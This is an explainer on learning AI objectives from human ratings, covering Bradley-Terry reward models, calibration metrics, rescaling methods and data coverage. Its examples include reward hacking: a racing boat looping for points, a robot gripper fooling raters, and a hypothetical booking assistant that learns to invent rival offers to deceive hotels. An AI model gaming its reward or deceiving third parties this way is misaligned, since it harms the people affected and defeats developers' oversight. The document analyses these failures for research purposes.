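# Learning an AI system's objective from human ratings of varied actions: calibration methods and their limits

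## How an objective is learned from people's ratings of actions

An AI system that improves by trial and error needs an objective, a way to rank some actions above others. In chess, the rules provide one by defining who wins. No such rule defines whether a reply is helpful or a robot's walk looks natural, so developers often get the objective from people. They show people examples of what the system might do, record which ones they like, and fit a scoring function to the answers. They then train the system to score well on that function. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known after the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022.

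An action is anything the system might do that a person can judge, such as a reply, a movement, or a sequence of steps on a website. Raters are the people who score actions or say which of two is better, and the actions they see form the action set. A specification is a statement of the system's objective. It can be a written document of rules and principles or a reward model, which is a learned function that gives each action a number meant to reflect how good people would judge it. The policy is the system's rule for choosing actions.

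Designers sometimes write the scoring formula by hand. White, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* that an expert has to work out how each situation and action bears on the goal, and may then spend a long time adjusting weights and trade-offs to keep the system from finding a bad way to score well. OpenAI ran into this problem in 2016 with a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The game gave points for hitting targets, and the boat learned to loop through three of them instead of finishing the race.

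Anyone watching could tell that this was bad racing, and RLHF relies on that ability. People can often recognise good behaviour that they could not define. Telling a good answer from a bad one is also far easier than writing a good one, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave an early demonstration. Non-experts compared pairs of short stretches of behaviour, and from those comparisons alone, without access to the game's score, a system learned to play Atari games and move simulated robots. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions, and about an hour of a person's time was enough to train some complex new behaviours.

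### From ratings to a policy

The process starts with a set of actions to rate. For a language model, developers collect prompts and have the model generate two or more replies to each. By this stage the model has normally been trained on example answers, so its replies have the form of an answer. Models write differently, and Lambert reports that developers prefer replies from the language model being trained, or a closely related one, because the reward model will have to score replies like those.

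Raters then judge the replies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey, gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on many language models. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change, and the rater prefers this second answer. The dataset records the prompt, the preferred reply and the other reply. In many interfaces, raters also mark how much better one reply is on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly discard this information before training and keep only which reply was preferred.

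Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, while a language model's judgement costs less than a cent. Many developers therefore use language models for part of the judging. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy but have little systematic bias, while a language model's judgements are consistent but have systematic biases that pass to everything trained on them.

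The third step turns the choices into scores. It nearly always rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Give action A a score rA and action B a score rB. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give each action a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring action a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. In practice, the training program computes a penalty for each comparison, equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.13 if the chosen action scored 2 higher than the other, 0.69 if the two scored the same, and 2.13 if the chosen action scored 2 lower, so confident mistakes change the scores most. For text, the scoring function is usually a language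 model whose final layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number.

The formula's predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so a score of zero has no meaning of its own. The formula also gives each action a single number, so it cannot represent circular preferences, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, even though real preferences may be circular. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the formula as a local approximation to a complicated process of judgement, good for the kind of actions that raters saw, and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of value.

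In the last step the policy trains on the reward model. The policy produces an action, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring actions more likely. The loop repeats many times without a person in it. This is the economic point of the method, since a limited stock of judgements can then guide training on far more actions than anyone could look at. It is also the risky part. The reward model has errors, and an optimizer that searches for high scores will tend to find the errors that run in its favour. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying. In the form that Liu and colleagues give, the policy maximizes

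expected score − τ × (divergence of the policy from a reference policy)

The reference policy is typically the model before this step. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference policy's, and the positive number τ sets how heavily to penalise that movement. A large τ keeps the policy close to the reference policy's behaviour and limits what it can gain from the ratings.

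One variant, direct preference optimization, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. For mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, developers now do much of their training on those checks and use human judgement for qualities that no program can verify, such as tone and helpfulness.

### A booking assistant

As an example, suppose an AI assistant books hotel rooms. Each of its actions has two features: m, the money it saves the user, and d, which is 1 if the assistant deceives the hotel (for example, by inventing a rival offer) and 0 otherwise. The users' true score for an action is m − 4d, so a deception bothers them as much as losing four units of savings.

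Raters see only three actions, written as (m, d), which are (1,0), (2,0) and (3,0) and have true scores of 1, 2 and 3. If the raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, they pick (2,0) over (1,0) 73% of the time and (3,0) over (1,0) 88% of the time. The developer fits a reward model of the form a·m + b·d. Setting a to 1 reproduces both percentages, so with enough data the developer can determine a.

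The comparisons don't determine b, because d is 0 on both sides of every pair. The b term therefore drops out of the difference, and any value of b fits equally well. Liu and colleagues state the general rule that comparisons can identify only those combinations of weights that change the difference between scores. If b stays at 0, where the developer started it, the fitted score is m.

Now the policy finds (5,1), a large saving obtained by deceiving the hotel. The reward model scores it at 5, though its true score is 1, and ranks it above the honest (3,0). The model predicts that 88% of users would choose the deceptive booking over the honest one, but the true figure is 12%. A policy trained on this reward model will learn to deceive hotels, and the developer's data would not reveal the error, because the model fits every rated pair.

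Reward hacking is when a system scores highly on its stated objective by doing something its designers did not want. The CoastRunners boat did this with a hand-written score, and the booking assistant does it with a learned one. Showing people the action does not always prevent reward hacking. In 2017 OpenAI described a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead held its gripper between the object and the camera, and people who saw this misjudged it as grasping. No rater saw the deceptive booking, so that failure is a problem of coverage, meaning how much information the rated actions provide about the actions the policy will choose.

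### Ratings and comparisons

The booking developer could have asked for a numerical rating of each action instead of a choice between two actions. That would not have exposed the deception, because all three ratings would still have been of honest bookings. But ratings and choices provide different information.

A comparison yields a single bit, which records which of two actions the rater prefers. It does not record how much better that action is or whether it is any good. White and colleagues point out that a rater who sees two poor actions cannot report that both are poor. Two actions that look alike are also slow to compare, and the answers may be unreliable. Absolute ratings avoid these problems but have others. Raters have to use the scale consistently, and their standards may drift as they tire. One rater's "good" may also be another's "ok", a problem that comparisons avoid because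 a rater's general harshness affects both actions equally. Ratings also do not distinguish between two actions given the same rating.

White and colleagues built a method that learns directly from ratings. It divides the range of predicted scores into bands, one for each rating class, and places the boundaries so that each band holds as many rated clips as people put in that class. They had 20 participants train simulated robots, with 30 minutes for ratings and 30 for comparisons. Participants gave about 14 ratings a minute, versus 8.7 comparisons a minute. On the two tasks with a measurable outcome, the robots that learned from ratings did about as well as or better than those that learned from comparisons.

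The gap in speed is less impressive than it looks, because each comparison involves two clips. Participants got through more than 17 clips a minute when comparing and 14 when rating. The rating task was also about as easy as such a task can be, since participants only had to judge a clip of one or two seconds as good or bad. In a separate test on one robot, with one of the researchers as the rater, three to seven rating classes worked better than two, but eight worked worse. The researchers thought this was because it is hard to give so many classes a clear meaning.

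For language models, by contrast, opinion favors comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* holds that they are often easier and more reliable than numerical scores, and Lambert describes training on comparisons as common practice, with ratings kept as supplementary information. The two positions are compatible because a rater can see at a glance whether a simulated cheetah is running fast, but the score they give an essay depends on what else they have read that day. Some datasets combine the two forms by having raters or language models score several replies to a prompt, after which the developer pairs the best-scoring reply with a lower one. This turns ratings into comparisons but discards the information about absolute quality that was the main reason to ask for ratings.

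### Learned and written specifications

A reward model specifies an objective through a very large number of fitted weights. Nobody can read the objective from those weights, so a developer finds out what the model rewards by scoring actions with it. The alternative is to write the objective down in words. In 2024, OpenAI published its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and Anthropic has a comparable document that it calls a constitution.

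A written specification can cover actions that nobody has rated. For example, the rule "save the user money, but do not deceive anyone" forbids (5,1). But the rule has no scale, since it contains no number like the 4 in the users' true score. It also leaves open whether the assistant deceives a hotel by not revealing how much the user would have been willing to pay. With a written specification, a developer can use ratings to check the document instead of fitting a function to them. The developer asks raters to judge actions that the document permits or forbids, then looks for cases where the raters and the document disagree. A disagreement may mean that the document needs a new or clearer clause, or that the raters overlooked something.

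In practice the two kinds of specification overlap. Raters who supply comparisons usually work from long written instructions, so a document already shapes many learned reward models. Anthropic's constitutional AI method goes further by having a language model choose between two replies according to a written principle. Training then uses those choices as it would use human ones. A published document does not guarantee that a system follows it, and Lambert says a major unknown is how much effort developers put into making models follow their specifications.

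### Three meanings of calibration

Someone has to check any specification, learned or written, against people's judgements. For learned scores, a good match is usually called calibration, a word that covers three properties. Probability calibration means that when the model gives a 70% chance that raters will choose an action, they choose it about 70% of the time. Scale calibration means that a given score stands for the same quality across raters, prompts and sources of actions. Pairwise calibration means that a set of reward models reflects the spread of opinion in a population, splitting over each pair of actions in the same proportion as the raters do. The booking model has full probability calibration on the actions that people rated, where its 73% and 88% are exactly right, but it still ranks the deceptive booking first.

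## Matching scores to the judgements of raters

The Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two actions' scores into the probability that a rater will choose one over the other, so a developer can check a reward model's scores against people's choices. The check requires comparisons that were not used in training. For each pair, the developer records which action the model scored higher, the predicted probability that the rater would choose it, and whether the rater did. The developer then groups pairs with similar probabilities into bins and compares the average prediction in each bin with the share of pairs in which the rater chose the higher-scored action.

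The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps over all the bins:

ECE = sum over bins of (pairs in the bin ÷ all pairs) × |share of pairs where raters agreed − average predicted probability|

*On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2023) applied this measure to reward models, using ten bins of equal width. Later studies have often used ten bins too.

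Suppose a model gives its favoured action a 90% probability in each of 100 pairs, but raters agree on only 70 of them. The gap is 0.20, and since every pair falls into one bin, the ECE is also 0.20. The model is overconfident. A probability of 90% corresponds to a score difference of 2.20 (the natural logarithm of 90/10), while 70% corresponds to 0.85. Dividing every score difference by about 2.6 therefore brings the predictions down to 70% and removes the error. This method is called temperature scaling, and the divisor is the temperature. Real score differences vary from pair to pair, so the developer chooses the single temperature that makes the raters' choices in a separate set of comparisons most probable. Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, and multiplies the score difference by a and adds b before converting the result to a probability.

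Temperature scaling never changes which action the model prefers, so raters still agree with it on 70 pairs out of 100. But it does change how strongly the scores influence the policy. Dividing all scores by 2.6 leads to the same best policy as keeping the scores and multiplying τ, the weight on divergence from the reference policy, by 2.6. A developer who doesn't correct the overconfidence is in effect using a τ that is 2.6 times too small.

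In 2022, Anthropic plotted how often its reward models agreed with crowdworkers against the difference in score between two replies. Models trained only on comparisons of helpfulness followed the Bradley-Terry curve closely, while models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident. These results held for replies like the ones people had rated, but the scores became a poor guide to raters' judgements once training pushed the policy towards much higher scores.

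### How a low calibration error can mislead

Preference datasets usually store each pair with the chosen reply first, and *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) describes how this can distort calibration measurements. If the developer measures calibration on the pairs as stored, the first action always wins. If a model gives one action in each of 100 pairs a 70% chance of being preferred, and raters prefer that action in 70 of them, the model is perfectly calibrated. In the stored order, it gives the first-listed action 70% in 70 pairs and 30% in the other 30. Since the first-listed action always wins, the gaps are 0.30 and 0.70, and the ECE is 0.42. On pairs stored this way, a model could reach an ECE of zero only by predicting the raters' choices with certainty.

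The fix is to enter each pair twice, once in each order and with opposite outcomes. Using only the probability of the option the model scores higher, as in the definition above, gives the same overall error.

Even a correctly measured ECE can improve when the training labels get worse. Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and trained reward models on the altered data. The ECE fell from 0.183 to 0.086, while accuracy dropped a little, to between 93% and 95% of its peak. The flipped labels had pulled the predictions towards 50%, which happened to offset the models' overconfidence.

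The extreme case is a model that predicts 50% for every pair. If the order of the two actions is random, the first one wins half the time, so the ECE is zero. But the model is useless for training a policy because it scores all actions the same.

The Brier score detects this. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability that the first action wins and y is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The model that always outputs 50% scores 0.25. The overconfident model from the example also scores 0.25, because its squared error is 0.01 on each of the 70 pairs where raters agreed with it and 0.81 on each of the other 30. Its overconfidence cancels out the benefit of predicting the raters' choices better than chance. With a temperature of 2.6, its Brier score improves to 0.21. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, report the ECE of the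 methods they test but do not use it to choose between them, because a model that always predicts the average rate has no calibration error.

### Training with proper scoring rules

A developer can also build calibration into training. The tool for this is a proper scoring rule, a penalty that is lowest on average when the model reports the true probability. Suppose 70% of raters prefer action A and the model reports p. Its expected Brier penalty is

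0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p² = (p − 0.7)² + 0.21

The expected penalty is lowest at p = 0.7, and the remaining 0.21 comes from disagreement among the raters, which no prediction can remove. Some sensible-looking penalties have their minimum elsewhere. If the penalty were the absolute difference between p and the outcome, its expected value would be 0.7 − 0.4p, and the model would do best by predicting 100%.

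Reward models become overconfident even though the logarithmic penalty they normally train on is proper too. The guarantee concerns the average over all raters and pairs, whereas training uses a finite set of pairs, most of them with one label. A large model can learn to rank nearly all of those pairs as the rater did, and widening the gap between the two scores then always reduces the penalty. Zeng and colleagues call the resulting extreme scores over-rewarding, and found that training on a mixture of datasets with differing preferences typically produced high calibration error.

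*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses proper scoring rules to train autoraters, language models that judge replies in place of people. An autorater reads a prompt and two replies, A and B, and reports the probability p that a randomly chosen rater would prefer B. In one version, a reinforcement learning algorithm gives the autorater a Brier reward of 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the rater chose B and 0 if the rater chose A. An answer with no readable probability gets zero. Another version uses the logarithm of the probability that the autorater gave to the rater's actual choice. The researchers prove that, over the whole population of pairs and raters, an autorater can maximize the Brier reward only by reporting the true share of raters who prefer B. The logarithmic version has the same property, except for probabilities very close to 0 or 1.

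They also compared two ways to use 50,000 labels. In the first, 5,000 pairs got ten labels each, and the autorater learned by ordinary fine-tuning to write down the average. In the second, 50,000 pairs got one label each, and the autorater learned from the rewards. An average of ten labels is less noisy than a single label but still rough. If the true share is 70%, the average has a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. The table gives results for two open-weight models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Squared error here compares the predicted probability with the average of ten fresh labels per pair.

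| Method | Gemma: squared error | Gemma: ECE | Gemma: agreement with majority | Qwen: squared error | Qwen: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probabilities (logits) | 0.116 | 0.129 | 81% | 0.178 | 0.210 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.083 | 81% | 0.117 | 0.153 |
| Fine-tuning, 5,000 pairs with ten labels | 0.097 | 0.097 | 83% | 0.114 | 0.134 |
| Brier reward, 50,000 pairs with one label | 0.076 | 0.088 | 87% | 0.089 | 0.102 |
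| Logarithmic reward, 50,000 pairs with one label | 0.093 | 0.114 | 85% | 0.119 | 0.147 |

The Brier reward gave the lowest squared error on both models, but on Gemma, temperature scaling had the lower expected calibration error (ECE), 0.083 against 0.088, with one fitted number and no retraining. Temperature scaling shrinks all of the model's confidence by the same factor, which corrects the average but leaves every wrongly ranked pair wrong. Training with the Brier reward also changed the rankings, and agreement with the majority rose from 81% to 87%, so a developer who looked only at ECE would have picked the worse judge.

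Li and colleagues conclude that it is better to label many pairs once than few pairs ten times. Their experiment doesn't isolate that choice, because it changed the training method along with the allocation of labels. Fine-tuning on written numbers may itself have hurt performance, since it doesn't directly reward writing 0.6 instead of 0.1 when the target is 0.7. The logarithmic reward used the same 50,000 single labels as the Brier reward, and on Qwen it did slightly worse than fine-tuning on 5,000 pairs. So the scoring rule mattered at least as much as the spread of the labels. Settling the question would require training with the Brier reward on both sets.

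A larger reservation is that all of these labels came from another language model, not from people. The researchers had Gemini-2.5-Flash choose between the replies while playing randomly drawn personas, and used the spread of its answers in place of the spread of human opinion. They also tested their autoraters on 1,000 pairs that three human experts had each judged. The Gemma autorater trained with the Brier reward agreed with the majority of experts on 73% of the pairs, against 66% for GPT-4. This test measures how often an autorater picks the reply that most experts preferred, but it doesn't show whether 70% from the autorater means that 70% of people would agree.

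Whoever supplied the labels, an autorater's probabilities for "B is better" should add up to 1 when it sees the same two replies in both orders, but often they don't. When asked for a probability without special training, Qwen-2.5-7B gave consistent verdicts on only 50% of pairs after the order was swapped. Training with the Brier reward raised this to 90%, partly because the training data contained each pair in both orders.

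### Calibration when the policy changes

A reward model has to score whatever the policy produces, and the policy changes throughout training, so a model calibrated on a fixed test set may not stay calibrated. Agnihotri and Kapoor measured calibration during training, on a task where they could check every answer.

The reward comes from a decision model, a language model with an added layer that outputs a probability for each option in a multiple-choice question. The researchers ask it whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct, presenting the options in both orders, then average the two results and apply Platt scaling. They fitted the scaling's two parameters once, on 1,024 answers from four other language models, and kept them fixed. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, for 100 steps using the resulting probabilities as the reward, and it produced 25,600 answers during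 training.

The decision model's expected calibration error (ECE) on those answers was 0.074. The same underlying language model had an ECE of 0.141 when the probability was read from its choice of next word and adjusted with the same Platt procedure. Throughout the run, the decision model's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true share of correct answers, so the policy did not find a growing class of wrong answers that scored well. The policy's accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as the 76.9% it reached when it trained on the answer key.

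This supports the claim that a decision model can stay calibrated when the policy changes, at least for a small model over a short run, but calibration got worse when the difficulty of the problems changed. When the researchers trained only on problems that the policy mostly failed, the decision model gave an average probability of 0.28 to answers of which 17% were correct. A likely cause is the Platt shift, b, which reflects the proportion of correct answers in the labelled set, about 36%. That would explain why the predictions were too high on the hard problems, where fewer answers were correct, and slightly too low on the full training set, where the untrained policy solved more than two-thirds of the problems in at least half of its attempts. The decision model was also overconfident on code. Of the programs it scored above 0.9 before any scaling, only 74% worked. A hundred labelled programs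 were enough to cut the calibration error on code from 0.142 to 0.090, so it makes sense to keep collecting a few labels as the policy and its tasks change.

The experiment has two limits as evidence about human ratings. First, the decision model predicts whether an answer is correct, which is a matter of fact, rather than what people would prefer. Second, the better-calibrated reward did not clearly train a better policy. The rival with twice the calibration error reached 75.5%, and the difference of 1.3 points, from one run of each, is within the noise. The training algorithm compares several answers to the same problem and rewards those that score above their average, so it depends mainly on the order of the answers. Zeng and colleagues, however, report that lower calibration error in reward models was associated with better-aligned language models. The two findings suggest that calibration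 helps most when a developer uses the size of a score, and less when only the ranking matters.

### Giving scores a fixed meaning

Probability calibration concerns the differences between scores, so a developer who wants, for example, to withhold any reply that scores below 2 also needs scale calibration.

Ordinary comparison data can't put the scores for different prompts on a common scale, because both replies in a pair nearly always answer the same prompt. A cooking reply that scores 3 may therefore be worse than a legal reply that scores 1.

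One way to fix the scale is to train on ratings with named levels. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that gives each reply a probability distribution over whole-number scores from 1 to 9 instead of a single score. The probability that reply A beats reply B is then the chance that a number drawn from A's distribution exceeds one drawn from B's. Training on this probability still fits only comparisons, so the method also labels some replies "bad", "normal" or "good" and trains the model to keep them within 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9 respectively. On the benchmark RewardBench, the ECE was 26.72% for the original language model, 10.62% after training on comparisons, and 5.18% with the quality labels. These errors are for placing replies in the three levels, using reference labels that GPT-4o and people had checked, so they are not comparable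 with the errors for pairs above.

*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) takes its levels from users' follow-up messages in real conversations with language models. A reply is at level 1 if the user rejects it outright, 2 if the user corrects an error, 3 if the user engages positively, and 4 if the user expresses satisfaction. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% contained no explicit feedback and only 1% were positive, so the researchers used a language model to find and classify the useful ones, and ended up with 186,000 examples. Their reward model estimates the chances that a reply exceeds levels 1, 2 and 3, and the score is 1 plus the sum of these chances. If they are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the score is 1 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.2 = 2.8.

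After Platt scaling, this model had an ECE of 2.76% on pairs of replies, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM, an established reward model. It also separated satisfactory from unsatisfactory replies across different prompts better than models trained on comparisons did. The second test somewhat favoured this model because the 948 test cases came from the same collection of conversations as its training data and were labelled by the same procedure.

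A developer who already has a reward model can correct it without new labels by replacing scores with ranks. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) samples 100 replies to each training prompt from the reference policy. The corrected score of a new reply is the share of those 100 that it outscores, with ties counting half. A reply that beats 93 of them gets 0.93, whether the original scores for that prompt ran from −10 to 10 or from 2.1 to 2.3. Such differences in spread distort policy training, because a prompt with inflated score differences pulls the policy further from the reference policy than it should. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt does no harm in training, since the policy has no effect on which prompts it gets. The researchers plotted scores against ranks for ten random prompts and found that the relation differed from prompt to prompt.

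A hundred replies per prompt give a usable estimate of each reply's rank. By a bound the researchers cite, there is a 95% chance that no estimate is off by more than 0.14. Policies trained on ranks had higher win rates at the same divergence from the reference policy on two dialogue tasks, helpfulness and harmlessness, and roughly matched the best existing methods on summarization. The researchers used a larger reward model to decide wins, and its choices matched human labels in about 77% of cases.

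A rank of 0.93 means that a reply is better than most of what the reference policy produces, not that it is good. If all 100 reference replies are bad, the least bad of them still ranks near the top. The correction also preserves the order of the original scores within each prompt, so a bad reply that the reward model scores highest still ranks first.

### Scores for answers from different models

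Reward models can also favour the writing of particular language models. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, detected this with the help of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The site turns the votes into an Elo rating for each model, a system that comes from chess. The expected win rate of model O against model R is

1 / (1 + 10^((Elo of R − Elo of O) / 400))

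A lead of 100 points corresponds to a win rate of 64%. The researchers compared these rates with those that reward models predicted. The reward models scored one small model, Gemma-2-9B-it-SimPO, far higher than its standing with human voters justified, and sometimes higher than much stronger models. This model and the others that the reward models overvalued had all been through preference optimization, which trains a model towards answers that score well.

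CHARM corrects the overvaluation by subtracting one number from the overvalued model's scores. Suppose a reward model scores model O's answers 2 higher than model R's on every prompt, and so gives O an 88% chance of winning, even though the two models have equal Elo ratings. Subtracting 2 from each of O's scores brings the predicted win rate to 50%. In practice the gap varies between prompts, so the researchers search for the offset that makes the average prediction match the win rate implied by the Elo ratings. They then use the adjusted scores to decide which answer wins on each of 20,000 prompts, and train the reward model further on those results.

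Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, the reward model with the worst mismatch, improved from 68.7% to 73.9% accuracy on the chat part of the RM-Bench benchmark, and from 69.9% to 71.5% on average. Further training on unadjusted results left the average at 70.0%, so the gain came from the correction. The other reward models improved less, and the one that started with the least mismatch got slightly worse.

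The correction also changed which styles won, which is a reason for caution. Emojis appeared 2.4 times as often in winning answers as in losing ones before the correction, and 0.6 times as often afterwards. An offset lowers the score of every answer from the overvalued model, good or bad, so the reward model may partly learn to penalise that model's habits. The method also treats the Chatbot Arena votes as correct, so any bias those voters have towards a pleasing style remains in the target.

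### Raters who use a scale differently

When people give numerical ratings, their scales have to match as well. Suppose Ana's ratings average 4 and Ben's average 6.5, both with a spread of about one point. A 6 from Ana is stronger praise than a 7 from Ben. A quick correction is to subtract each rater's average from their ratings and divide by their spread, which turns Ana's 6 into +2 and Ben's 7 into +0.5.

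This assumes that Ana and Ben saw equally good actions. If Ben happened to get the better ones, the correction wipes out a real difference. Item response models, which psychologists developed for scoring tests, avoid the assumption by estimating the quality of the actions and the severity of the raters together. In the version named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, applied to raters who mark each action as good or bad,

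P(rater marks the action as good) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(quality − severity)))

The probability of a good mark follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with the rater's severity in place of the other action's score. An action of quality 1 has an 88% chance of a good mark from a lenient rater with severity −1, and a 50% chance from a strict one with severity 1. Scales with more than two levels need an extra threshold for each additional level.

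The estimates depend on raters judging some of the same actions. If two teams of raters never judge the same action, and nobody assigned the actions at random, a team's low scores could equally well mean that it is strict or that it received worse actions, much as any weight on deception fitted the honest hotel bookings. Giving every rater a few dozen actions in common solves the problem with little extra work.

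Severity cancels out in comparisons, but raters can still differ in how sharply they distinguish between two actions. An extended model multiplies the score difference by a sensitivity for each rater, which is close to zero for someone who answers almost at random. Ignoring these sensitivities makes the predicted probabilities less well calibrated. For example, when the true score difference is 1, two raters with sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 choose the better action 88% and 62% of the time, or 75% on average if they judge equal numbers of pairs. A single Bradley-Terry model can't match their average at both small and large differences, whatever its temperature. If fitted to those pairs, it would predict 97% for a difference of 3, but the raters' actual average there is 91% because the less sensitive one is still wrong nearly one time in five.

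All of these corrections treat severity or sensitivity as a fixed trait of the rater. A rater who is lenient about most bookings but harsh about deceptive ones has a different opinion about what is good, and a correction that treats this as a quirk of how they use the scale would lose that opinion in the averaging.

### Errors that an average conceals

ECE and the corrections above all use averages, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a model makes predictions with 70% confidence on 200 pairs, half about cooking and half about medicine. Raters agree with it on 90 of the cooking pairs and 50 of the medical ones. The overall agreement is 70%, so the ECE is zero, even though the model does no better than chance on the medical pairs.

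Real reward models vary in this way. Zhu and colleagues divided their prompts into categories and measured the mismatch with human votes in each, with zero meaning perfect agreement. The mismatch ranged from 0.32 for mathematics and reasoning to 0.89 for factual questions. Because the categories had been defined beforehand, a separate offset could be applied to each, which raised average accuracy on RM-Bench from 71.4% to 72.3%.

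A small number of labels can strongly affect a reward model's accuracy on some kinds of request and barely affect it on others. While building their dataset, Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the total, in which a user had complained about a correct refusal. Without those corrections, the smaller of their two reward models preferred the proper refusal in 29% of test pairs instead of 90%. Its accuracy on chat, mathematics and code changed by a percentage point or less, and its accuracy on harmless requests where the helpful answer was right rose from 72% to 97%. A developer who watched only overall accuracy could have missed the failure on refusals.

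Checking subgroups requires ratings in each of them, and some kinds of action have none. Anthropic's 2022 reward models were well calibrated on ordinary replies but confidently wrong on a few test cases that compared an honest admission of ignorance with a polished but misleading answer. People wrote the worst of these cases by hand, while the replies in the training data all came from language models. The booking assistant fails for the same reason, and correcting its scores does not help. Dividing them by a temperature leaves the deceptive booking in first place, and ranking that booking against a hundred honest ones that save less money gives it the top score of 1.00.

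## Coverage: which actions the ratings say anything about

Rescaling could not fix the booking assistant's scores because the developer's data lacked coverage. Ratings cover a policy to the extent that they determine how the actions it chooses score relative to the other actions it could have chosen, so the same ratings can cover one policy well and another not at all.

### Measuring coverage in the booking example

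The developer's fitted score is a·m + b·d, where m is savings and d is deception. A comparison informs the weights a and b only through the differences in m and d. If raters judge each pair of the three honest bookings once, those differences are (1,0), (2,0) and (1,0).

Statisticians collect such differences in an information matrix, M, the sum of x xᵀ over the rated pairs, where x is a pair's feature difference. Here each diagonal entry adds up the squared differences in one feature, which gives 1² + 2² + 1² = 6 for savings and 0 for deception. The other entries are zero, so M = diag(6,0). The squared uncertainty about a new comparison with feature difference x is

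xᵀM⁻¹x = (difference in m)² / 6 + (difference in d)² / (entry for deception)

The ratings cover the honest booking (5,0) even though nobody rated it. Its squared uncertainty against (3,0) is 4/6 ≈ 0.67, provided the score rises linearly with savings. The deceptive booking (5,1) differs from (3,0) by (2,1), so the second term is 1/0 and the uncertainty is infinite.

Adding one pair that differs only in deception, such as (2,1) against (2,0), changes the matrix to diag(6,1). The squared uncertainty about (5,1) against (3,0) then becomes 4/6 + 1 = 1.67. With ten such pairs, it falls to 0.77. A million more comparisons of honest bookings would shrink the first term almost to zero but leave the second unchanged.

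These figures treat all comparisons as equally informative. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information in a comparison is also proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that a rater picks the first action. This product is 0.25 for a toss-up but only 0.018 for (2,1) against (2,0), where 98% of users pick the honest booking. A few ratings of that pair are enough to show that deception is bad, but estimating how bad it is takes many more.

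Variety does not guarantee coverage either. If the developer collects a million bookings from every country and price range, but all of them are honest, b stays undetermined. Adding deceptive bookings doesn't help if raters only compare them with each other, because d is then 1 for both bookings in each pair. Features that always change together cause a similar problem. If the longer reply in every rated pair is also the more accurate one, the developer can't tell from the choices which quality the raters liked. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) points out that if the pool of actions lacks a feature direction that the best policy uses, no labelling strategy can recover that direction, however well it selects pairs.

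The calculation covers only the features in the model. If the developer had left out d, the squared uncertainty about (5,1) against (3,0) would have been 0.67, low enough to seem reassuring. A reward model for text has thousands of internal features, none of them labelled "deception".

### How poor coverage magnifies errors

Theorists summarise coverage in a single number, the coverage coefficient. In its simplest version, each action's ratio is the probability that the best policy chooses it divided by its share of the data, and the coefficient is the largest of these ratios. If the best policy chooses some kind of booking 20% of the time and the data contain it 1% of the time, the ratio for that booking is 20. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the classical result for learning from a fixed dataset. When the coefficient is finite, the amount of data that suffices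 for a near-optimal policy grows in proportion to it. When it is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee doing better than the policy that produced the data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the coefficient depends on the best policy, which developers are trying to find, so they can't simply look it up.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, use an average instead of the largest ratio. Their coefficient C is the square root of the mean squared ratio, with the mean taken over the reward model's training distribution. For scores between 0 and 1 they prove that

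|average predicted score − average true score| ≤ C × (root-mean-square error on the training distribution)

where both averages on the left are over the policy's own actions. Suppose 1% of the rated bookings are deceptive, and the reward model scores honest bookings perfectly but deceptive ones 0.5 too high. Its root-mean-square error on the training distribution is 0.05, which looks small. A policy that always deceives chooses deceptive bookings 100 times as often as they occur in the data, so C = √(0.01 × 100²) = 10. The bound allows an average error of 0.5, and that is exactly the error the policy exploits.

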